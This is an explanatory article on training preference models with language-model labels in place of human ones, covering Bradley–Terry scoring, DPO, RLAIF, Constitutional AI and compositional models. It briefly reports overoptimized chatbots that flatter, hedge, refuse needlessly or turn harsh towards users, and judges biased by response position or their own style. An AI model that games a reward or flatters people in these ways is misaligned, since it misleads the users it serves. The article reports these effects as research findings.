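# Using language models in place of human labels in preference modelling

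## What a preference model is and what human labels contribute to it

A preference model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict which responses people will prefer. Developers of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, use these scores to guide training and to choose between drafts. When the score serves as the reward in training, the preference model is also called a reward model. Preference models are usually trained on a large set of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. Each recorded choice is a human label.

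Developers settled on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A label is relative, so it can be useful even when both responses are wrong, if one is less wrong than the other.

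### From comparisons to a score

To build a preference model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number once the model has read the whole response. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their scores $r$:

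$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose two explanations of photosynthesis score 1.5 and 0.3. The difference is 1.2, which the logistic curve $\sigma$ turns into 0.77, so the model predicts that a person will pick the first explanation 77% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same prediction. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

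Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $n$ labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, it maximizes the average log-likelihood:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the annotator in the example picks the explanation with the higher score, the pair contributes log 0.77, or −0.26, to the log-likelihood. If the annotator picks the other one, it contributes log 0.23, or −1.46, and the gradient on the score gap is more than three times as large. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, and mistaken labels are often among them.

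In its usual form, the formula also implicitly assumes that all annotators share one underlying scale of preference, as Liu and colleagues note. Suppose 60 percent of people firmly want short answers and 40 percent firmly want long ones. The best-fitting score gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone leaned slightly towards short answers, choosing them 60 percent of the time, so we cannot tell from the fitted scores whether people disagree strongly or share a weak preference.

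### What developers do with it

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the quantity to maximize is

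$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the original, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. It also moves the output away from what the policy would normally produce, by log n − (n − 1)/n on the same measure, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

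Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on the labelled pairs and does without a separate preference model. It starts from the penalized objective above, whose best policy has a known form: $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Solving for the reward gives $\tau \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. One can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula where the scores used to stand, and minimize

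$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Training widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the starting model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and still needs preference labels.

### When the score rises and quality falls

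A preference model uses limited data to estimate what people would actually prefer, and all of these methods optimize for its output. Researchers call that output the proxy score and what it estimates the gold score. Overoptimization occurs when a method optimizes so strongly for the proxy score that it keeps rising while the gold score stalls or drops. In early chatbots, the symptoms included stock phrases, hedging, flattery and needless refusals.

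Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the problem by letting a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the public. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller models learned from those labels, and the experimenters then optimized against the small models while watching the large one. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed a simple curve,

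$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. More labels gave higher gold scores and a milder decline, but below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size.

Gains from additional labels appear to grow slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The predicted curve fitted closely in a test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape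 of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Over that range, the number of labels increases 500-fold, but the square root of log M rises by only about 40 percent. The pattern also held when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. However, human disagreement is not all random noise, and both experiments used a single model with a single set of preferences to represent everybody.

### What a comparison costs

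Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at about 1 dollar or more, sometimes above 10 dollars, compared with less than a cent for a judgement from a strong language model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human sample for labour alone, dividing an earlier project's reported crowdworker bill by the number of samples it yielded. Their machine-made pairs cost 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization, including the cost of generating the conversations. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) earned an average of 15 dollars an hour, and at that wage 1.30 dollars pays for about five minutes of reading and deciding.

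The unit price understates the total cost of human labels. Preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, so each new model needs new labels. Lambert describes as small a contract of around 500,000 dollars, delivered over six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Difficult subjects also require qualified annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions to judge some 40,000 pairs, with three to five people per pair, and required those who worked on science or programming to have a relevant degree or work experience.

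Banerjee and colleagues also compared human and machine-made preference pairs at equal cost by using them to tune three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, partly with DPO. The machine-made pairs did at least as well as those from any human source at every budget from 100 to 1,000 dollars. This is not very surprising, since 1,000 dollars bought only 769 human comparisons. At 13,000 dollars, human data gave better results than the best machine-made result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarization. A language model graded the results, and this may have biased them towards models trained on another language model's choices.

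### How often people agree

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Human annotators agree more than that, but they still often disagree. In a small check by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 80 percent of 50 helpfulness comparisons and 60 percent of 50 summarization comparisons. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80 percent agreement among people on 300 sampled prompts and above 90 percent among language models, which shows that the models are consistent with one another but not that they are right.

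The largest of the recent unfiltered samples comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for any preference model trained on the labels. That ceiling looks too low, because all three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. A model that always chose the majority's preference would therefore match a randomly picked expert about 86 percent of the time.

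People do not fully agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called that response much better, and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators is indecision over close calls.

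Published datasets can show much higher agreement, usually because they have been filtered. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement; the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but only after keeping the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropping pairs where even those differed widely. For an earlier dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 through similar cleaning and the removal of annotators the team did not trust. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which used the individual judgements, found 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for another dataset, MultiPref. Whether the cleaning removes carelessness or real differences of taste depends on what the labels are for.

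### Three things a human label can supply

Someone has to choose whose preferences the preference model should reflect and which qualities matter when they conflict. Part of that choice is made in the instructions, before any labelling. For example, Wang and colleagues told annotators of program code to check whether it had enough comments. Annotators make the rest of the choice as they label, using their own sense of what is better where the instructions don't cover a case. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes two ways of understanding the annotators' role. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers can overrule them freely. If annotators instead have some authority of their own as representatives of the public, the designers cannot simply discard an answer they dislike.

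Labels also carry evidence about particular cases, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point of an article or whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The answers don't depend on who the annotator is, so a better-informed source could replace a human. High agreement is a sensible sign of quality here, as Coyne argues, because the annotators should be converging on the same fact. It is the wrong test when the labels are meant to represent a population with divided views. The filtering described above is therefore easy to defend for program code but much harder for jokes or political tone.

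Finally, human labels provide a check on the finished model. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score start to fall because they had built it themselves. A developer training a real chatbot has no gold score, and the proxy score will keep rising after users start to like the answers less. New comparisons by people who did not contribute to the training data can reveal this decline. The check needs far fewer labels than the thousands used to train a preference model. With 400 comparisons, a developer can estimate how often people prefer the new model to the old one, to within about five percentage points.

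Most of the money goes on evidence about cases, which is also where a language model can most plausibly take over. It can enter the process at several points:

- It can compare two responses in place of the annotator. A model in this role is a judge, its choice is a model label, and training on such labels is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.
- It can score separate features of a response, such as factuality or enough detail, while a small set of human choices fixes how much each feature counts, as in the compositional preference models of Go and colleagues (2024).
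- It can propose the features, which reaches beyond evidence into the choice of aim.
- It can write the response pairs, under instructions that make one member better than the other from the start.
- It can help find labels that cohere, through a search for the set of answers that best fit together by the model's own lights, with no human examples at all.

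## Asking a language model which response is better

The most direct substitute for a human annotator is a language model judge that makes the same comparisons. In statistical terms, Liu and colleagues use the judge's probability of preferring a response in place of the human probability, and the method works to the extent that the two match.

### From a question to a soft label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The Google researchers used general-purpose models from the company's PaLM 2 family as judges, without training them for the task.

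The judge's input begins with instructions. These can be a single question about which summary is better, or a page that resembles the guidelines for human annotators, with definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage. A few solved examples may follow. The source text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, come next. The input ends with "Preferred Response=", so the model's next output should be a number.

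The judge can also reason before it answers. Researchers replace the ending of the prompt with a request to discuss both responses, then attach the model's explanation to the original input and ask for the number.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The label is calculated from the probabilities of "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one, rather than from the number the model writes. If "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "2" has 0.18, the first response gets 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. This fraction is called a soft label, while a person's recorded choice, either 1 or 0, is a hard label.

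The order of the responses affects the result, which is known as position bias. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a response scores 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Its final label is 0.65, which still favours it but less strongly. If the scores were 0.8 and 0.2, the label would be 0.5, which is right because the judge's answer depended entirely on position.

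On a summarization task where PaLM 2 judges saw each pair in both orders, the largest model chose the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, the middle one for 21 percent and the smallest for 56 percent. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first response and the smallest nearly always the second. A judge answering at random would choose the same position half the time, so the smallest model's raw answers are nearly useless. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can still recover some information. If a response gets a probability of 0.3 when shown first and 0.9 when shown second, the raw answer is "2" both times, but the average is 0.6 in that response's favour.

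The preference model then trains on the soft labels. Let $p$ be the label for response $y_1$ and $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ the difference between the two scores. Training minimizes

$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big]$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A label of 0.65 therefore pulls the score gap towards 0.62, and a label of 0.5 pulls the scores together. A hard label has no such resting point, and on its own it would push the gap wider without limit.

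A soft label measures the judge's confidence, but the Bradley–Terry model treats it as the share of people who would prefer the response. When the public is evenly split on a question, a judge can still assign 0.95 to one response, and the preference model will learn a near-consensus that does not exist.

### How closely a judge matches human choices

Lee and colleagues chose the judge's instructions by testing them on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons per task that people had already labelled. Human labels therefore helped to set up the judge, even though the preference model never trained on them. With the best instructions, the judge agreed with the human choice 78.0 percent of the time on summaries, 69.1 percent on helpfulness and 72.1 percent on harmlessness. Earlier researchers had found that people agreed with each other 73 to 77 percent of the time on summaries. This comparison favours the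 judge, because it was tested only on pairs of summaries where the annotators had been confident.

Changing the prompt made a modest difference. Asking the judge for its reasoning usually raised agreement by one or two percentage points. Solved examples helped on harmlessness but not on the other tasks, and including eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. The size of the judge mattered more. With the same prompt, agreement on summaries was 78.0 percent for the largest model, 73.8 for the middle one and 62.7 for the smallest.

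However, a judge's agreement with people is an uncertain guide to how useful its labels will be. Lee and colleagues trained two summarizers that differed only in the judge's prompt. With one prompt the judge had agreed with people 78.0 percent of the time, and with the other 76.1 percent. People preferred the first summarizer by 59 to 41, but the preference model used to train it matched held-out human choices less often than the other did, 74.2 percent of the time against 77.9 percent. To find out which labels are better, a developer has to train a policy on each set and ask people to compare the results.

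### Written principles in Constitutional AI

The idea of training on a model's comparisons is older than this work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* to make a chatbot less harmful without any human labels for harmlessness. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, to take the place of those labels.

In the first of two training stages, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, repeating this process several times. A new model learned to imitate the rewritten answers, which gave the next stage a less harmful starting point.

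In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge received them as options A and B, along with a randomly drawn principle for choosing between them, such as picking the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the judge assigned to the two options became soft labels. Varying the principle made the resulting preference model more robust than using a single one.

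Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But once the judge had written out an argument for one option, it put nearly all the probability on that option, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got the best results by forcing every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. By the formula above, this limits the score gap that best fits any one label to 0.41. The preference model still learns which response is better, but the policy gets less extra reward for exaggerating the difference.

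Bai and colleagues removed human labels only for harmlessness, and the system still relied on a good deal of human judgement. The preference model trained on 182,831 model comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied over 40 percent of its labels. Bai and colleagues had also used human labels to train the helpful model that wrote the first answers. People wrote the solved examples for the judge, 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the principles, the choice of which the paper describes as fairly ad hoc. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

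Crowdworkers rated the new models as less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison favoured the new models. The human labels were collected when annotators tended to reward evasive replies, such as a flat refusal to answer. For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection if both were equally harmless. This penalized the evasiveness that the older labels had encouraged, so the result is weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do. It more strongly supports the use of written principles for a practical reason. When developers' aims change, they can rewrite a sentence and have the model label the responses again, whereas human labelling would have to start over.

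Changing the source of the labels did not prevent overoptimization. With too much training, the models became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help.

### Model labels and human labels compared

Constitutional AI mixed human and model labels, so it could not show how well either would work alone. Lee and colleagues tested them separately. They took existing sets of response pairs with human labels, had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one preference model on each set of labels. They then used each preference model to train a small PaLM 2 policy. The baseline was the same small model after only supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example responses.

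People then ranked the responses without knowing which policy had written them. For harmlessness, they instead rated each response by itself, because many pairs were equally safe. The table gives the results as percentages. People tend to favour longer responses, and both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. The last column therefore gives Lee and colleagues' estimate of what the figure would be if the responses were equally long.

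| Measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarization** | | |
| Model labels preferred to baseline | 71 | 59 |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73 | 61 |
| Model labels preferred to human labels | 50 | 47 |
| **Helpful dialogue** | | |
| Model labels preferred to baseline | 63 | 61 |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 64 | 61 |
| Model labels preferred to human labels | 52 | 50 |
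| **Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless** | | |
| Baseline | 64 | 64 |
| Human labels | 76 | 78 |
| Model labels | 88 | 91 |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, results from human and model labels did not differ significantly. Length accounts for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries for both kinds of label. On harmlessness, the model labels gave clearly better results, even though the preference model trained on them matched held-out human choices slightly less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7 percent versus 72.1 percent). The human labels in this test came from an earlier Anthropic dataset and may not have closely matched what the raters at Google considered harmless.

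Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including judging the pair in both orders and writing out the reasoning, while a human label cost 67 cents. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. Model prices have since fallen, so model labels are now much cheaper relative to human ones.

In the same work, a preference model trained on both human and language-model labels did no better than one trained on human labels alone. The summarizer trained with the mixed labels beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Combining the labels might be expected to help if the two sources made unrelated mistakes. However, the researchers tested only one simple mixture on one task, and they suggest other ways to combine the labels.

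The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences data, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit comments. After they adjusted for length, neither model labels nor human labels meaningfully improved on the baseline, so the failure is not evidence against model labels in particular. The result shows that the choice of dataset can matter more than who labels it, and that the equal results in the table come from tasks where preference training was already known to work.

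### Scoring a response directly

A preference model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training. As the policy changes, its responses look less like those examples, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out the preference model and having the judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training.

As with comparisons, they used the probabilities instead of the judge's written answer. If $P(i \mid y,x)$ is the probability of the rating $i$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the score is the average rating weighted by these probabilities:

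$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y,x)$$

Suppose the judge assigns probability 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. The score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale scores to the range from −1 to 1. With a linear mapping, 7.1 becomes 2 × (7.1 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.36.

The fractions are useful because whole-number ratings produce many ties. With weighted scores, two responses whose most likely rating is 7 can get 6.8 and 7.2. Ties matter because some current training methods sample a group of responses to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all eight responses in a group get a 7, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore proposes testing judges on how often they give the same reward to two responses in a group, and to the whole group,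 as well as on their accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested direct scoring with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, to save computation. People preferred the resulting summaries 74 percent of the time over the baseline's, and 60 percent of the time over those of a policy trained with a preference model that used the same judge. Adjusting for length reduces these figures to 65 and 56 percent. On helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the baseline 66 percent of the time.

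The main drawback of using the judge during training is that it has to run on every response the policy writes. When the judge only labels a fixed set of pairs, developers run it on just those pairs, so they can use a much larger model.

A judge that rates one response at a time can't be biased by the order of the responses, but it must apply the same scale to each one. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that, for both people and models, the ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of the same pair in 60 percent of cases. If the two ratings always differed, a random ranking would disagree with them only half the time, so many of these conflicts are probably pairs with equal ratings where the ranking still picked a winner. If so, some of the disagreement comes from the coarseness of the scale, which probability weighting reduces.

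### Does the judge have to be stronger?

A win over the supervised baseline shows that the judge's labels were useful, but not whether comparing responses was the best use of the judge. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that in many open projects the policy first learned to imitate demonstrations (example answers) from GPT-3.5, then trained on labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. They suspected that the labels were mostly making up for weak demonstrations.

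To test this, they trained models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, in two ways. The first trained each model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then used direct preference optimization to train it on GPT-4's choices between responses to the rest. The second trained each model only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

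Training on GPT-4's choices usually raised the win rate substantially, by more than ten percentage points in some cases. But training to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in GPT-4's place.

A small simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why. It has 100 possible responses, a teacher whose answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers rank around the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student close to its level. If the student instead learns which of its own answers are better, it improves but stays well behind, because good answers rarely appear in the pairs. The simulation exaggerates this disadvantage, since in the experiments with real models one response in each pair came from the teacher.

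Sharma and colleagues also used the same model as judge and evaluator. This should favour a policy trained on the judge's choices, so they are right to find it striking that imitation still won. But language models also tend to favour their own writing, and imitation taught the policies to write like the evaluator. No people compared the results, so we cannot tell how much of imitation's success came from better answers and how much from matching the evaluator's style.

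Lee and colleagues ran a partial test of the objection when they repeated the summarization experiment with a judge no larger than the policy. People still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly different from the 71 percent with the large judge. After adjustment for length, both figures are 59 percent. A judge can therefore improve a policy of its own size, and this one did so even though it favoured the same position in more than half of all pairs.

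This result does not rule out the objection, because the demonstrations were weak here too. The baseline was trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, and people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the large judge to the users' summaries 79 percent of the time. A small judge could easily recognize a better summary. The 66 percent win rate for direct scoring in helpful dialogue is not adjusted for length, but it is stronger evidence because the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy would have learned nothing new by imitating the judge's answers.

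The objection seems right about the open projects it was aimed at, and about any developer with access to a much better model. That developer should try copying the better model's answers before paying for its comparisons, which can cost more because the judge has to read two responses. The objection is weaker for a developer whose own model is already among the best, because there is no stronger model to copy. Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim to feedback from models. People compare answers more easily than they write them, so human comparisons can teach a policy things that human demonstrations leave out.

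It is less clear how capable a judge must be in absolute terms. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, a set of slides that accompanies his book, places the threshold at GPT-4 and describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as too unreliable to supervise other models. However, *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports good labels from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that first answers the prompt itself, then criticizes the two responses using its own answer as a reference, and then chooses between them. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model on some human-labelled pairs before it labels the rest. Weak judges can evidently be useful with this kind of help, but a developer who simply asks which response is better needs a more capable judge.

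### Model labels in current training

According to Lambert, feedback from language models became the default after early debate over whether it worked. He credits UltraFeedback, a large 2023 dataset of preference labels from language models, with starting the boom in direct preference optimization. Few developers train a model specifically to judge responses, because the leading general models already do it well.

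Anthropic still uses a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the version released in January 2026 directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. This version relies more on explaining principles than on fixed rules, but it keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. As in 2022, people write down what they want, and a model applies it to individual cases.

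Language models now also judge answers to factual questions. Liu and colleagues describe a medical system from 2025 in which GPT-4o marks answers as correct or incorrect, and these marks serve as the reward. Here the model replaces an expert who knows the answer, so it must be able to tell which answers are correct.

Academic studies tend to find that model labels perform about as well as human labels, but Lambert reports that the leading companies treat their human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage. Some of its value may lie in the prompts and in what users reveal by their behaviour, more than in the labels. He also cites a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels. Noise tends to cancel out as labels accumulate, but bias does not. If a judge slightly favours confident answers, training on more of its labels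 will teach that preference more firmly.

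## Scoring separate features and fitting their weights to human choices

A judge that compares two responses has to assess the qualities of each and decide which qualities matter most. Compositional preference models separate these tasks. A language model rates each response on a list of features, and human choices determine how much each rating counts.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* because ordinary preference models tend to overfit their training data, and it is hard to tell why they score one response above another. The method can also correct some of a judge's biases. For example, if a judge gives too much weight to detail, fitting the weights to human choices can reduce it.

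### From thirteen ratings to one score

Go and colleagues chose 13 features. Eight are merits: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and enough detail. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider the user's individual preferences.

For each feature, the judge reads the conversation and a short question about the response, then answers with a whole number from 1 to 10. For "enough detail", 1 means "too little detail" and 10 means "very detailed". The scales for faults also run from bad to good, so a 10 for repetition means the response does not repeat itself. Each feature has its own prompt, so rating one response takes 13 calls to the judge. The researchers added response length as a fourteenth feature because it helped on one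 of their two datasets.

Ratings vary much more on some features than on others, so the method puts them on a common scale. It subtracts the feature's average over the training data from each rating and divides by the feature's standard deviation. A standardized score of 1 means the response is one standard deviation above average on that feature.

The preference score is a weighted sum of these standardized scores. If $r_c(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on feature $c$, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight of that feature, the model predicts

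$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum in place of a neural network's output. Fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, in which the inputs are the differences between two responses' feature scores and the target is the human choice. A labelled pair contributes

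$$(1-p)\,\big[r_c(x,y_w) - r_c(x,y_l)\big]$$

to the gradient of the log-likelihood for weight $\lambda_c$, where $p$ is the probability that the current weights give to the human choice. If people keep choosing the more detailed response when the model expected the opposite, the weight on detail rises. The researchers also penalized large weights. They chose the form and strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the weights to four-fifths of the training data and testing them on the rest.

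The method still needs human comparisons to learn how to combine the 14 scores for each response. For the main experiments, Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and usually fitted a model to 10,000 at a time. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses, and the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP).

### A worked example

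In one HH-RLHF prompt, a user asks what a person can create with Java. One response says that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. The other is the single word "Robots". The table shows their standardized scores on the three features with the largest weights when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

| Feature | Weight | Java description | "Robots" | Difference | Weight × difference |
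|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.422 |

The last column sums to about 0.83, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.70 that a person would prefer the description. This calculation leaves out the other 11 coefficients. Go and colleagues give the scores for two of those features. The responses tie on readability, and including the difference in attention to context would raise the sum to 0.93 and the probability to 0.72.

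Factuality supplies half of the total, despite having the smallest weight of the three, because the two responses differ so much on it. We can work out from the spacing of the published scores that the original ratings differed by two points on helpfulness, two on detail and eight on factuality. GPT-3.5 gave the description 10 out of 10 for factuality and "Robots" 2 out of 10. But people do program robots in Java, so "Robots" is a poor answer rather than a false one. Its poor overall quality seems to have lowered its factuality rating.

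GPT-3.5 also made the opposite mistake when it rated a response about the Mona Lisa that named an invented painter and dated the work to the late 18th century. It gave the response 5 out of 10 for factuality, which was above the training average, and the same rating for detail as a correct answer. Fitting the weights to human choices cannot correct such errors, because it can only reduce the weight on factuality for all responses, including those rated correctly.

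### What the choice of features contributes

Go and colleagues write that their features provide an inductive bias that "bootstraps learning human preferences". An inductive bias is an assumption that steers a model towards some patterns before it has seen any data. "Bootstraps" here means giving the model a head start, not the statistical technique of resampling data.

The head start comes partly from the researchers, who decided which qualities were likely to matter, and partly from the judge, which learned to recognize factuality or relevance during its own training. An ordinary preference model in these experiments had to fit about 3 billion parameters to the same labels, so it could learn to reward a phrase that happened to be common in the chosen responses. The compositional model has 14 weights to fit, and it can reward a phrase only if the phrase changes one of the ratings.

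The same restriction prevents the model from learning about qualities missing from the list, except where they correlate with a listed one. For example, none of the 13 features covers safety. If the judge rated a clear, accurate guide to making a poison as helpful and detailed, the model would score it highly, and more human labels would do little to change this. The omission did not affect the researchers' tests, which used comparisons about helpfulness, but a developer of a public chatbot would need to add a safety feature.

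### Stability across training samples

To test how much each method depends on its particular training data, Go and colleagues trained two models, A and B, on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. They used a small language model, Flan-T5-Large, to write up to 256 responses to each of 100 new prompts. For each prompt, they took the response that A scored highest and compared A's score for it with B's.

Choosing the response that A scores highest favours responses that A overrates. If B gives them much lower scores, A's high scores came from chance features of its training sample. The gap between the two models' scores normally widens as the number of candidates grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a response that A badly overrates.

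The researchers tested compositional models with two judges, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They also built the ordinary preference model on Flan-T5-XL. The gap between A and B was much smaller for the compositional models than for the ordinary one. To limit computation, they evaluated the GPT-3.5 version with at most 16 candidates per prompt. Each response requires 13 calls, so choosing among 16 takes 208.

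A small gap shows that the fitted weights barely depend on the sample, but it does not show that the scores are right. For example, a rule that scored every response by its length would have no gap. Models A and B use the same judge, so both repeat its mistakes about factuality, and those mistakes do not widen the gap.

The researchers then varied the number of training pairs from 100 to 10,000. The two compositional models became consistent with each other once they had more than about 500 pairs, while the ordinary models remained inconsistent until they had many more. This is the paper's main evidence that the method saves human labels. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 500 pairs cost $650 and 10,000 cost $13,000. However, the experiment measured only consistency, so although it shows that more labels would hardly change the weights, it doesn't show that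 the resulting model is good.

### Comparison with models trained on more data

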